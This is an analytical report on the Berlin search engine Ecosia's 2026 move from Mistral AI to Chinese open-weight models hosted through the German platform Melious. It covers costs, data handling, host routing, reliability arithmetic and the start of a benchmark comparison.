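# Ecosia's switch from Mistral AI to Chinese open-weight models

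## Ecosia, its AI features and the companies involved

In October 2026, Christian Kroll, founder and chief executive of the Berlin search engine Ecosia, told Politico that the company was leaving Mistral AI, the French firm that had been its main AI supplier since May. According to TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026), Ecosia would instead use the German platform Melious to access several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

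Press reports on 8 October, such as heise online's *Adieu Mistral* (2026), put the models' Chinese origin in the headline. Onizuka (2026), in *Ecosia lâche Mistral pour des IA chinoises*, treated the switch as a setback for European digital sovereignty, meaning the ability of a state, company or user to run essential technology without a foreign party being able to read, change or withdraw it. Assessing that view requires some knowledge of how Ecosia works, because several companies help produce each answer and they do quite different jobs.

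### How Ecosia earns its money

Kroll founded Ecosia in 2009. Its income comes mainly from advertisements beside the search results, which Microsoft and Google supply. Ecosia says these partners auction keywords to advertisers and pass on a share of the revenue. It says it earns a few cents per click. Ecosia gives all its profits to climate action, with 80% going to planting and protecting trees.

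In October 2026 Ecosia reported a monthly income of €4.04 million, 20 million users, and €104.9 million spent on climate action so far. The user figure is hard to check. For the EU's Digital Services Act, Ecosia estimated that it had 3.4 million monthly users in the EU as of February 2024, excluding people who had refused analytics cookies. Ecosia is small by either figure. About 90% of Europeans search with Google and around 5% with Bing, according to DW's *Can Europe build itself a rival to Google?* (2024).

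Ecosia's unusual ownership limits what it can build. In 2018 it adopted a legal form called "steward ownership". In *Trees not profits*, Kroll set out two irreversible restrictions: nobody can sell shares at a profit or hold them from outside the company, and nobody can take profits out. The Purpose Foundation, which helped to arrange the structure, says in its profile *Ecosia* that the company has about 120 staff and a "golden share", whose holder can veto any attempt to undo the rules.

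A company with such rules cannot promise investors a return, and training a large AI model takes investors' money. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single funding round, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. At its October rate, Ecosia would need about 35 years to bring in that much revenue. On the help page about its AI features, Ecosia says it buys models because it lacks the funds to train one, does not want to divert money from climate action, and expects that training would use far more energy than running an existing model.

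Even AI that Ecosia buys is hard to fund with advertising. Advertisers pay for searches like "cheap flights to Paris" but rarely for ones like "what is photosynthesis", the kind people tend to ask an AI. An unnamed engineering manager told Asplund, in *Product manager at Ecosia on building AI-powered summaries with search*, that Ecosia was then buying its summaries from Exa, an American search company, for about $300,000 a month and showing them some 500,000 times a day. That is roughly two cents per summary, the same order of magnitude as the revenue from an ad click, and most summaries don't lead to a click.

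The manager said that AI search on its own lost money per user. Ecosia paid for it to keep people from leaving. In its trials, 5 to 10% more new users came back after a week if they saw the summaries, and 3 to 5% more after a month. These figures deserve some caution because the dates in the interview are inconsistent. The manager places the start of the Exa contract in February 2023, "about 1 year ago", but also mentions a joint search index that Ecosia began only later in 2024. The figures are still plausible as orders of magnitude, and they explain why the price of a model matters so much to a company that offers its AI for free.

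According to the same interview, Ecosia had considered Google and Microsoft as AI suppliers, but its search contracts with them were an obstacle. Its engineers had also kept Exa-specific code separate from the rest so that they could change suppliers quickly.

### AI Overviews, AI Chat and the Staan index

Ecosia has two main AI features. AI Overviews are short summaries above the ordinary search results, with links to their sources. AI Chat is an assistant on a separate page where users can ask follow-up questions, upload documents or generate images, which come from another supplier, Black Forest Labs. Ecosia lists Overviews as available in 13 countries and Chat in 35.

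The manager in Asplund's interview described how Overviews worked with Exa. Software first judged whether a query was complex enough to need a summary. If it was, Ecosia's server passed it to Exa, which searched the web, condensed several sources into one text and returned it with the links. Ecosia now gets its search results from Staan, a European index, and a language model writes the text. The model's own knowledge therefore matters less than how faithfully it summarises what the index finds. Mistakes or slant can enter through the choice of pages or through the wording.

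Chat relies more on the model, which can answer from its training data. That data can be out of date, and Ecosia warned users that an earlier version of Chat had no information from after June 2024. In "Web Source" mode, the model consults the live web for every question.

A search index is a database of web pages from which a search engine retrieves and ranks its results. Building one is expensive, so small search engines usually pay to use Google's or Microsoft's. In 2024, Ecosia and the French search engine Qwant set up a joint venture, European Search Perspective (EUSP), to build their own. Other programs query this index through a service called Staan, short for Search Trusted API Access Network. Tech.eu's *Ecosia partners with Qwant, launches own EU search alternative* reported that EUSP, unlike Ecosia, can take outside investors, and that it offers the index to other companies, including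 makers of generative AI.

The index went live in France in August 2025. The first target was half of French queries by the end of that year according to heise online's *Ecosia and Qwant launch web search via European index*, but 30% according to Tech.eu. By the summer of 2026, most of Ecosia's French traffic ran on the new index, and the company wanted to answer most German queries from it by the end of the year, according to its *EUSP search results are now live in Germany*. The rest still comes from Bing and Google, according to Ecosia's *Search Result Providers*. Ecosia was working to reduce its dependence on American search technology well before it changed its AI supplier, but had only partly succeeded.

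Ecosia calls its AI "100% optional", but users who want to avoid it have to turn some features off. Overviews are on by default, and auto-routing can send a complicated query from the results page straight to Chat unless the user disables it. Since the summer of 2026, desktop users have been able to turn off all AI features at once, an option introduced in Ecosia's *You can now choose AI-free search*.

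### Weights, tokens, developers and hosts

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer (the company that trains the model) adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model is good at predicting text. Training happens once per version and accounts for most of the upfront cost. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and it costs money for every question.

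During inference, software splits the user's text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model uses its weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. More tokens require more computation, and suppliers usually charge per million tokens, with separate prices for input and output. An Overview uses many input tokens because the model has to process the search results before it writes a few lines. Chat's "Think Longer" mode generates many output tokens because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

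The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A model with 31 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 62 gigabytes, which is more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Most companies that use open-weight models therefore rely on a host to run inference on its servers. The host and the developer need not deal with each other. For example, the search engine DuckDuckGo offers its users OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, but another company, Tinfoil, hosts both models and receives the users' questions.

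Published weights let outsiders test how a model behaves but not see what it learned from, because developers seldom release the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, a project that grades models by how much their makers disclose, criticised Mistral on this point in April 2026 and cited the Swiss Apertus models as a better example. Mistral also publishes weights, so the term "open-weight" does not distinguish the Chinese models from the French ones, though press accounts of the switch can leave that impression. Ecosia had been sending its chat requests to Mistral, the model's developer. Under the plan that Kroll announced, it would instead use Qwen, GLM or Kimi through a host that had no part in making the model.

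### From OpenAI to Mistral

Ecosia's chat assistant first ran on technology from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, most recently a small model named GPT-4.1 mini. Ecosia withheld users' IP addresses but sent the text of each conversation to OpenAI, which stored it for up to 30 days and had no permission to train on it. On an older version of its help page, Ecosia complained that the leading developers did not disclose how much energy their models used, so it could only roughly estimate its own footprint. In early May 2026, Ecosia still listed OpenAI as a supplier for chat.

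On 22 May 2026, Ecosia announced in its blog post *Our AI just got even better* that it was now running its AI "almost entirely on a European model provider". It did not name the provider. Two days later, the small Croatian site Fi Projekt identified it as Mistral in *Ecosia i Mistral AI se udružili* (2026), and the October reports agree. The move probably affected mainly Chat, because in March Ecosia had already listed Mistral Small 3.2 as the model behind Overviews.

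Among several benefits, Ecosia specifically promised users that third parties would no longer store their queries, "even temporarily", whereas OpenAI had kept them for a month. Fi Projekt attributed this change to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But the GDPR restricts storage without banning it, so the promise must have depended on Ecosia's terms with its supplier.

On energy, Ecosia wrote that the new model used far fewer resources than mainstream ones. It gave no figure and did not name the model, so readers could not check the claim. Ecosia also said it produced more renewable electricity than its AI consumed. That claim is about its solar investments, and a different supplier would not have changed whether it was true.

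The third benefit was independence, through European technology "not subject to political whims". A few weeks later, in its post about the German launch of EUSP, Ecosia cited the American government's ban on exporting software from the AI company Anthropic as proof that a foreign supplier's service can stop suddenly.

In a part of the 22 May post that attracted little notice, Ecosia also wrote that the European provider offered "a potential pathway to self-hosting our AI in the future". The company had already said in *What we're doing with AI* that it was working toward hosting its own models. It could not have hosted GPT-4.1 mini, because OpenAI does not publish the model's weights, but it could host some of Mistral's models and the Chinese ones. The October decision therefore looks like less of a reversal than the press made it out to be, although Ecosia clearly had not expected in May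 to drop its new supplier within five months.

### Mistral, the Chinese developers and Melious

Mistral, a Paris company best known to the public for its chatbot Le Chat, attracts more political hope than its size would suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that well-financed rivals in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as the only European start-up that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google. Il Sole 24 Ore put its value at around €11.7 billion and its revenue target at more than $1 billion a year by the end of 2026, well short of the leading American developers. Losing Ecosia was embarrassing because of who the customer was, though the loss of such a customer would hardly affect Mistral's finances.

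The three Chinese model families come from different companies. Qwen belongs to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group. By January 2026, users had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times from Hugging Face, the main public library for AI models, according to the industry blog Xpert.Digital. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one engineering team may download the same file many times. GLM comes from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University. Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a younger Beijing start-up.

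Melious is the newest and smallest of the companies involved. Four founders started it in south-west Germany in the summer of 2025, after one of them, Simon Jakobs, had struggled to find European infrastructure for AI in sensitive settings, according to Melious' *Founded on values. Focused on what's next*. The company sells access to more than 60 open-weight models through a single account, but does not train large models itself. The open-weight models run on the servers of several European hosts.

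## What Ecosia announced in October 2026 and what it runs

Ecosia announced its move to a European AI provider on its own blog in May, but its departure from Mistral became public through an interview Kroll gave to Politico. Later reports mostly retell that interview, often in translation, so his exact words are less certain than his main claims. Ecosia still named Mistral as its chat provider on its help page seven weeks after the interview.

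### The interview and its date

Politico published the interview on 6 October, according to a Korean report from 10 October, *에코시아, 5개월 만에 미스트랄 버리고 큐원·GLM·키미 채택…“비용 절반” 주장* (송, 2026).

Other coverage is consistent with this date but doesn't confirm it. 杨 (2026) summarised the interview in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* at 15:45 Chinese time (9:45 in Berlin) on 8 October and credited another Chinese site, ITHome, with relaying it, so Politico must have published the interview before then. heise online (2026) posted its own report late that afternoon. Two French articles followed in the evening, one by Onizuka and one by Cadot (2026), *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*.

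The two accounts agree on the main complaints, but some details changed between them. In 송's account, Kroll says training a leading model would cost billions of euros, while 杨 gives the figure in dollars. 杨 also reports that Ecosia doubted Mistral's neutrality, which 송 does not mention.

### Kroll's reasons for leaving

Kroll complained of repeated technical problems, above all overloaded servers. 송 reports his explanation that Ecosia was too big a customer for Mistral. Ecosia is a small company, but a free service can send a great many requests while paying little for them. The 500,000 summaries a day that Ecosia once bought from Exa average about six a second, with more at busy times. Whether a similar load would strain Mistral depends on how much capacity Mistral had set aside for Ecosia. Kroll did not give outage dates, a count of failed requests or a traffic figure.

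He was also disappointed with the quality of Mistral's models and said they were a year behind the competition. This claim is hard to check because the reports of the interview do not tie it to a particular model, rival or test. He was probably judging older models, since Mistral opened its new Large 4 to the public only on 6 October. 송 cites the news site Trending Topics, which found on Ecosia's help page that Ecosia had been using Mistral Small 3.2 for Overviews and Mistral Small 4 for Chat. Both are small models, well below the top of Mistral's range, so part of his disappointment may come from Ecosia's choice of models.

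Two of the complaints were unrelated to how well the service worked. One was that French electricity, with so much nuclear power in the supply, might not suit Ecosia's environmental goals. 송 and 杨 report this as one doubt among several, but Cadot put it in the headline and remarked that it took some nerve, given Germany's own energy mix. Kroll raised the doubt without giving any estimate of emissions or electricity use.

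The other was Mistral's ownership. Kroll argued that a company dependent on foreign investors' money could hardly count as truly sovereign. Politico added that Mistral had raised billions of euros from foreign investors, including South Korea's Samsung Electronics and the American chipmaker Nvidia. Kroll's argument depends on how much control these investors have, which the amount raised does not show.

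The second figure is Kroll's statement that Ecosia had cut its costs roughly in half. Kroll also said that quality and performance had improved. 송 points out that Politico published no starting cost, benchmark or billing record that would let anyone check these claims. "Half" could refer to the price per million tokens, the cost of an average answer or Ecosia's whole monthly bill, which don't always change by the same proportion. If a model costs half as much per token but writes twice as many tokens, each answer costs the same. "Performance" is also vague. Given the complaints about overloaded servers, Kroll may have meant speed and reliability as much as the content of the answers.

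The reports also differ on whether Ecosia had already made the saving. TechNode and 송 describe it in the past tense. If they are right, at least some of Ecosia's requests were running on the new models by early October. Alcolea (2026), in *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral*, reports Kroll saying in the present tense that the Chinese models cost half as much and perform better. A comparison of price lists could support that statement before Ecosia had moved any users.

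Kroll also argued that although Europe missed the first phase of the generative AI boom, its companies could still compete by building on open models instead of spending billions to train their own. He said that these models are improving quickly and that Chinese developers lead in making them. Politico noted that EU leaders and their advisers favour a similar approach. Mistral also publishes weights, so this general argument for open models is not a reason to leave Mistral in particular.

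Several of the complaints are about Mistral as a host more than as a developer. A different host could have dealt with both the overloading and the nuclear power by running one of Mistral's published models on servers outside France. Even the investors would then matter less, if Ecosia is right when it says on its help page that the developer of a self-hosted model has no access to it and no influence over it. The complaint about quality gives Ecosia the clearest reason to use another developer's models.

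### Mistral's response

Mistral did not respond to Politico's request for comment, according to 송. Guillaume Lample, its co-founder and chief scientist, came closest to a reply at a press conference on 5 October. He recommended testing Mistral's new model as soon as possible and offered early access that same day. He said that good models take time and that he believed Mistral was growing exponentially.

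Lample spoke the day before the interview appeared, if 송's date is right. A reporter may already have told him about Ecosia's complaints, or he may just have been promoting the next day's launch. 송 presents the remarks as Mistral's position but does not say what question Lample was answering.

In 송's account, his remarks address only the complaint about quality and don't mention overloaded servers, French electricity or foreign shareholders. He emphasised that Mistral gives customers the weights of its models, large and small, and works with them to adapt the models. This offer was close to what Ecosia wanted, since it had said in May that it hoped to host its own AI one day.

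On 6 October, Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, its most important launch of the year, and promised to publish the model's weights at the end of the month. Kroll's criticism appeared the same week.

### Ecosia's own account of its models

Ecosia's public pages showed little sign of a change in the weeks after the interview. On 22 October, Ecosia stated on its home page that it used small AI models, but it did not name a supplier or announce a switch there.

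In the 23 November version of its help page, Ecosia states that Overviews use Mistral Small 3.2 and come through Staan. On Chat, it writes: "Ecosia forwards your chat requests to our external chat provider, Mistral." Elsewhere on the page, it describes its models as a combination of open-weight models and Mistral. The page does not mention Melious, Qwen, GLM or Kimi.

Over the year, Ecosia listed the following models and suppliers:

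| Date | AI Overviews | AI Chat |
|---|---|---|
| March to early May 2026 | Mistral Small 3.2 | OpenAI |
| October 2026, as Trending Topics read the help page | Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 4 |
| 23 November 2026 | Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral, no version named |

The FAQ further down the page is closer to what Kroll told Politico. Ecosia says there that it already uses several models, "including Mistral and open-weight models", and chooses between them by type of query. It adds, "We will keep this approach going forward." Taken literally, this means Ecosia planned to keep using a mixture of models, perhaps including Mistral.

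Ecosia describes self-hosting as something it is still considering. It is "looking at" open models it could run on its own servers and adapt, and it explains why it "would" consider models from China. In most retellings, however, Kroll described a change that had already saved money.

The two accounts may describe different arrangements. With Melious, the models run on other companies' servers, so this is not self-hosting. Ecosia could be using Melious now while it decides whether to run its own servers later. In that case, the help page's assurances about self-hosting, such as fewer companies handling the data, would not yet apply to requests that go through Melious.

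The answers are undated, but Ecosia probably wrote at least some of them in response to the October coverage. Ecosia says that an open-weight model cannot "phone home" and acknowledges that some Chinese models repeat state positions on sensitive topics. It also makes Kroll's argument for building on open models instead of spending billions of euros on training. Like Politico, it mentions that European policymakers and advisers support the idea.

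Trending Topics found Small 4 on the help page in October, but by 23 November Ecosia no longer listed the model. This also suggests that someone edited the information about Chat during those weeks and either left Mistral's name in place or put it back.

### How the interview and the help page might fit together

Ecosia may be moving its users over gradually. heise online's headline said "Adieu Mistral", but the text below it said Ecosia would rely "verstärkt" (increasingly) on open-weight models. Alcolea used the future tense, writing that Ecosia "dejará de usar" (will stop using) Mistral. Ecosia's help page describes several models running at once, which would fit a gradual move. Ecosia may also have used at least one other supplier from the start, since its May announcement included the words "almost entirely".

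If Kroll's figure of one half refers to Ecosia's total AI bill, Ecosia had already moved more than half of its AI spending to new models by early October, unless it also saved money in some other way. Assuming Mistral's price for the remaining work stayed the same, moving exactly half of the spending would have halved the bill only if the new models were free. If Ecosia had moved 80%, the new models would have to cost 37.5% of what Mistral charged for the same work. If Kroll meant only the price of the requests that Ecosia had moved, the figure doesn't show how many there were.

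Another possibility is that parts of the help page are out of date. Ecosia seems to have written it at different times. The page lists 35 countries where Chat is available, but further down it calls Chat a beta feature that only some users can see. It also uses two names for the product, "AI Chat" and "AI Search". The sentence naming Mistral as the chat provider could be left over from the summer. But Ecosia seems to have edited the page in the autumn, and the sentence is part of its explanation of what happens to users' data. The GDPR requires companies to tell people who receives their data, or at least what kinds of recipients do. An outdated name in a help article would not necessarily break that rule, because Ecosia also has a formal privacy policy, but it would be a careless mistake where accuracy matters.

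Alternatively, Ecosia may have decided to keep Mistral permanently as one of several models. This is the most literal reading of the help page, and it fits Ecosia's stated practice of using different models for different queries. It fits poorly with the interview, because Kroll's remarks, as the press reported them, were about leaving Mistral, not just complaints about it. Ecosia may also have softened its position after the headlines about Chinese AI, though neither the home page nor the help page contains a correction of the interview.

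For Overviews, there may be no conflict. Mistral Small 3.2 is an open-weight model, so another host could be running it, and Ecosia could have ended its contract with Mistral while still using the model to write summaries. Ecosia tells users that the feature comes through Staan and which model it uses, but not whose servers run the model. Ecosia already listed the model before Mistral became its main supplier, so the November listing is weak evidence about the current contract.

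That explanation does not work for Chat, because in late November Ecosia's help page named only Mistral as the company that receives Chat requests. 송 reports that Melious' catalogue includes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, but their availability there does not show that Ecosia uses them. To settle the question, Ecosia would have to publish which model and host handle Chat, and since when. 송 also reports that Germany's environment ministry and Britain's National Health Service use the search engine.

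## How Ecosia can run Chinese models on European servers

Ecosia tells users how their questions reach its servers, and Melious tells developers what it does with their requests, so the two accounts together show the route a question would take under the plan Kroll announced. The link between the two companies is the least certain part, because neither Ecosia's privacy policy nor its help page mentions Melious, and Ecosia may have agreed on terms that differ from Melious' standard ones.

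### The route of a question

Someone in Hamburg might turn on Web Source mode in AI Chat and ask whether a walnut tree will harm nearby vegetables. The browser encrypts the question and sends it to Ecosia, generally to its nearest server, according to Ecosia's policy *We protect your privacy*, last updated on 21 May 2026.

Systems that draw on the live web normally run a search first and copy passages from the results into the prompt, the full text the model receives. The prompt also contains the operator's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation, because a model keeps no memory between requests. A one-line question can easily become a prompt of several thousand tokens. Ecosia says that Staan powers Overviews, so EUSP may be the company that assembles the prompt and calls the model.

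Next, Ecosia would send the prompt to Melious through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. Each request contains the text, the name of a model and a key that identifies the customer. Melious' router software picks a host that runs the model and forwards the prompt to it. The host keeps the model's weights loaded in the memory of its graphics cards so it can start answering quickly. The answer then travels back through Melious and Ecosia to the browser.

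With every answer, Melious returns a short record of the energy use, the emissions and the country where the model ran. According to Melious' *Routing*, the record also identifies the host. Ecosia could therefore tell its users where each answer was generated.

Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot play no part in running the models on European servers. Ecosia says a self-hosted model cannot "phone home", and this is also true of a copy on another company's servers, as long as the host's software doesn't send data out.

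### Who can read and store the question

The table combines Ecosia's policy and help page with Melious' *Privacy and data residency*. The last column shows whether each row describes Ecosia's own service or Melious' service in general.

| Who | What they can see | What they store | Documented for |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's browser | The whole conversation | The conversation | Ecosia |
| Ecosia | Questions, answers, uploaded files, IP address | IP addresses and files for up to 7 days, temporary chats for up to 2 days, chat history if the user turns it on | Ecosia |
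| Langfuse, a quality-monitoring service | A sample of conversations, with approximate location, device type and time | The sample, for up to 30 days | Ecosia |
| Melious | Prompt and answer | Request number, token counts, model, host, energy use and cost, but not the text | Melious in general |
| Host | Prompt and answer | Possibly short-lived operational logs | Melious in general |
| Model's developer | Nothing | Nothing | Neither; it follows from how open-weight models work |

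Melious' standard terms on storage look looser than the ones Ecosia had with Mistral. Under its Zero Data Retention policy, Mistral kept neither questions nor answers. Melious doesn't log questions or answers, but it lets hosts keep short-lived logs to monitor stability. The hosts may not train on customers' content or move it out of the EU, but Melious sets no time limit for the logs and doesn't rule out that they contain prompts. If they do, Ecosia could no longer keep its May promise that third parties don't store queries "even temporarily". Melious notes that its privacy page is not a data processing agreement, the contract the GDPR requires when one company handles personal data for another. Ecosia may have negotiated stricter terms in that contract.

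The May promise had exceptions from the start. Under Ecosia's policy, OpenAI is a backup when Mistral is unavailable, and it keeps the data it receives for 30 days. This backup probably explains why Ecosia said it had moved its AI only "almost entirely" to a European provider. It also makes Kroll's complaint about overloaded servers more serious, because whenever Mistral failed to answer, a user's question could go to the American company Ecosia had just left.

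Melious and the host both work with readable text, although Melious describes its service as "End-to-end encrypted", which usually means that the companies in between cannot read a message. When a customer's request contains the web address of an image, Melious fetches the picture, converts it and passes on the result in place of the address. It could not do this without reading the request. Encryption can still protect the text on its way between companies.

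### What Ecosia can change quickly and what it has to redo

Melious accepts requests in two formats, one designed by OpenAI and the other by Anthropic. Many programs already use one of these formats, so a customer can switch to Melious by changing the address to which its software sends requests, the key and the model name. Gcore (2026), which supplies Melious with network services, also presents this as a way to switch without rebuilding an application. Melious also translates some model names, so a program that requests "claude-sonnet-4" gets an answer from an open-weight model. This keeps old software running, but a careless tester could believe that the answers came from Claude.

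Ecosia was well prepared for such a change because its chat software already had to work with both Mistral and OpenAI. Sacra's *Ecosia makes search providers replaceable*, a digest of the interview with Ecosia's manager, concludes that speed would have been the hardest part of replacing Exa. Ecosia had worked hard to make summaries appear fast enough on a results page and would have had to test any new supplier extensively.

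Exa supplied search as well as summaries, but a new language model raises much the same problem. The user waits for the search, then for the model to process the prompt and produce its first token, and then for the remaining tokens. A new model affects the length of every wait after the search. With Melious, the wait can also vary between requests because the hosts don't all have the same hardware.

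Ecosia would also have to revise its prompts, because instructions that make Mistral Small write three sentences with links may make Qwen write five without them. It would have to repeat its safety tests too, since different models refuse different requests and make different mistakes. Ecosia says it tests models on sensitive questions, so it would need separate results for Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and new ones whenever it adopts a new version.

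The same model can behave slightly differently on two hosts. One host may round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, which can make the answers a little less accurate. Ecosia would have to test the model on each host it might use, or ask Melious to guarantee a minimum precision.

### Melious' hosts

Melious has no data centre of its own, according to Opper's *Melious*. Opper offers models through Melious, so a request can pass through two intermediaries before reaching a host.

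In June 2026, Melious' *Providers* listed nine hosts:

| Country | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Finland | Nebius, Verda and Tensorix (all Helsinki) |
| France | OVHcloud (Roubaix), Scaleway (Paris) |
| Germany | Infercom (Munich), IONOS (Frankfurt) |
| Ireland | Tensorix (Dublin, its second location) |
| Italy | Regolo (Milan) |
| Sweden | Berget AI (Stockholm) |

That makes six countries, although Melious put the number at eight. It may also have counted countries where some companies have their head offices. EUrouter, a similar platform, says Infercom is headquartered in Luxembourg. The network may also have grown since June. Melious advertises "9+" hosts on its product page and shows a sample answer from the Netherlands, which is not on the June list.

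Two of the hosts are in France, so moving to Melious does not by itself take Ecosia's requests off the French grid that Kroll had doubts about. The Dublin location also conflicts with Ecosia's stated preference for EU hosting "outside Ireland". Melious says its router can restrict requests to certain countries, but customers can't yet set this themselves, so Ecosia would have to ask Melious to keep its requests out of either country.

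Not every one of the nine hosts runs every model, so a customer has fewer than nine to choose from for a given request. If only two hosts run Kimi, a customer who asks for Kimi can use only those two.

### How the router chooses

Melious' router ranks the available hosts by price, speed and environmental impact. The customer chooses how much each of these counts by picking one of five settings:

| Setting | Price | Speed | Environment |
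|---|---|---|---|
| balanced (default for chat) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| speed | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| price | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| eco | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| batch (for work that can wait) | 80% | 5% | 15% |

The router uses live data on each host's current price per token, its speed in tokens per second with that model, the carbon intensity of its local grid and its recent error rate, then adds up the weighted scores. In an invented example, host A scores 0.9 for price, 0.5 for speed and 0.4 for environment, while host B scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Under "balanced", A gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 and B gets 0.70, so the request goes to B. Under "price", A scores higher, at 0.77 to B's 0.60. Melious doesn't explain how it converts euros or grams of CO2 into a score, or how much a recent error counts against a host.

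Ecosia has not said which setting it uses. The default would be a strange choice for a company that has publicly expressed doubts about French nuclear power, because the environment counts for only a fifth of the score. But "eco" can select a slower host, and speed matters a great deal for a summary above search results.

If the chosen host returns an error or takes too long, the router sends the request to the next one in the ranking. This is called failover. The customer sees an error only if all the suitable hosts fail. But the user has to wait while the first attempt times out, and a second company receives the text of the question.

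### Why busy servers slow down so suddenly

Kroll's main technical complaint about Mistral was overloaded servers. A simple queue shows why a service can work well for most of the day and then become almost unusable. Let S be the average time a server needs for one request, and let ρ, the utilisation, be the share of time it is busy. If requests arrive at random and the server deals with them one at a time, a new request finds on average ρ / (1 − ρ) others ahead of it. It waits S for each of them and then needs S for itself. The average response time T is therefore:

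T = S × ρ / (1 − ρ) + S = S / (1 − ρ)

With a service time of two seconds, users wait four seconds at 50% load, ten at 80% and 40 at 95%. The formula assumes that service times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few very long ones. Chat requests roughly fit this pattern, since some need a one-sentence answer and others a long essay.

Real inference servers process many requests at once, and a large supplier has many servers, which reduces delays. With two servers sharing one queue, the average response time at 95% load is about ten times the service time, instead of 20 times with one server. Large pools stay fast at higher loads, but they also slow down sharply once they are nearly full.

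Daily peaks make this worse. If servers run at 60% load on average and traffic at the busiest hour is 1.5 times the average, the load rises to 90%. In the simple queue, this raises the response time from 2.5 to 10 times the service time. Customers in the same time zones tend to be busy at the same hours, so a European supplier with mostly European customers can't count on their peaks falling at different times.

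### How much a second host helps

Failover protects against breakdowns as well as slow answers. A host that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If two such hosts fail independently, both are down at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, which leaves about 53 minutes a year without service.

Real hosts don't fail independently. When one breaks down, its customers move to the others. If two equally large hosts each run at 60% load and one fails, demand on the other rises to 120% of its capacity. Customers of other platforms may move to the same hosts at the same time. EUrouter, for example, also offers models from Infercom and IONOS, and lists Melious as a supplier. Three of Melious' nine hosts are in Helsinki, where a single regional power or network fault could affect all three. A bug in widely used inference software could hit hosts in several countries on the same day.

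Melious is another shared weakness. Every request has to pass through its API and router, although it advertises "No single point of failure". In July 2026, Melious moved its content delivery network, which distributes web traffic, and its domain name service, which tells computers where to find its servers, to Gcore. A fault in either could cut customers off even if all nine hosts were running. If Melious' own systems worked 99.9% of the time, the combined figure would fall from 99.99% to about 99.89%, or nearly ten hours of downtime a year. Two hosts behind one router are still much more reliable than one host, but most of the remaining risk is in the router.

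Melious also has no backup hosts outside Europe, so a request fails when all suitable hosts are full. This is better for privacy than Ecosia's earlier use of OpenAI as a backup, but it can leave users without an answer.

### Mistral's Priority Tier and Moonshot's shortage

Mistral had begun to address reliability before Kroll's interview appeared, introducing a Priority Tier with guaranteed service levels in August 2026. It is not known whether Ecosia bought it. If Ecosia had paid for guaranteed service and still encountered overloaded servers, its complaint would be much more damaging to Mistral than if it had stayed on the standard service.

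A supplier can keep such a guarantee by reserving servers or by handling premium requests first. The second method adds no capacity, so it slows standard requests. If premium requests use 30% of capacity in the simple queue at 95% load and interrupt all others, they take about 1.4 times the service time on average, while standard requests take almost 29 times, up from 20. If Mistral used a method like this, a customer that stayed on the standard service could have had slower responses in August.

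Chinese developers run short of servers too. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new sign-ups for Kimi K3 because of heavy demand. A company that depended on Moonshot's own service would have had no advantage over a Mistral customer. Ecosia's advantage under the new plan comes from the published weights, which let several hosts offer the same model. Mistral's open-weight models can have the same advantage, since Melious offers them too.

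### A developer's service, a platform or Ecosia's own servers

TechNode presents access to several developers' models as the main difference between Melious and Mistral. There are others, and self-hosting, which Ecosia has been considering since at least May, would change the picture again:

| | Developer's own service | Multi-host platform | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | One developer's, including unpublished ones | Open-weight models in the catalogue | Any open-weight model that fits the hardware |
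| Other companies that process the prompt | One | At least two | None, if Ecosia owns the servers |
| When a server fails | The developer fixes it or the customer uses a backup | The router tries another host | Ecosia needs its own backup |
| Who pays for idle servers | The developer, which spreads the cost over its customers | The hosts, which do the same | Ecosia |
| Who decides when to replace a model version | The developer | The platform and its hosts | Ecosia |

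Ecosia calls self-hosting the "gold standard of data protection", which is reasonable in that fewer companies are involved. Ecosia would also control the exact version and precision of each model, so its test results would stay valid until it changed something itself.

The drawback is that Ecosia's own servers would face the same queueing limits as a supplier's. To keep the average response time at twice the service time in the simple queue, Ecosia would have to leave its servers idle half the time. It would also need enough servers for the busiest hour, and most would be little used at night. Melious' hosts can fill quiet hours with other customers' work.

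The hardware Ecosia would need also depends on the model's size. Mistral Small or one of the smaller Qwen models can run on one or two data-centre graphics cards. Moonshot's older Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up around a terabyte at one byte each. Twelve 80-gigabyte cards couldn't hold them, even before counting the memory needed for users' conversations, so Ecosia would need a cluster for every copy it ran. Ecosia says it uses small models by design, and even a company of 120 people can realistically host those itself.

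Ecosia could also combine the two by running a small model on its own servers for everyday traffic and sending the overflow and the hardest questions to Melious. Common open-source inference programs such as vLLM accept OpenAI's request format, so Ecosia's software could use both with few changes.

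## Quality and cost compared with Mistral

Ecosia has published no test results or bills to support Kroll's claims that Mistral's models were a year behind and that the new ones cost half as much. Public test scores and price lists provide indirect evidence, which supports the quality claim fairly well for the months when Ecosia was a customer and the cost claim less well.

### What the Artificial Analysis index measures

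Most of the rankings in the press coverage come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version is a weighted average of nine tests in four groups that count equally: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Six of the tests, worth 70% of the score, give the model tools such as a command line and let it work through many steps. In one of them, the model has to change real software well enough that the project's maintainers would accept the change.

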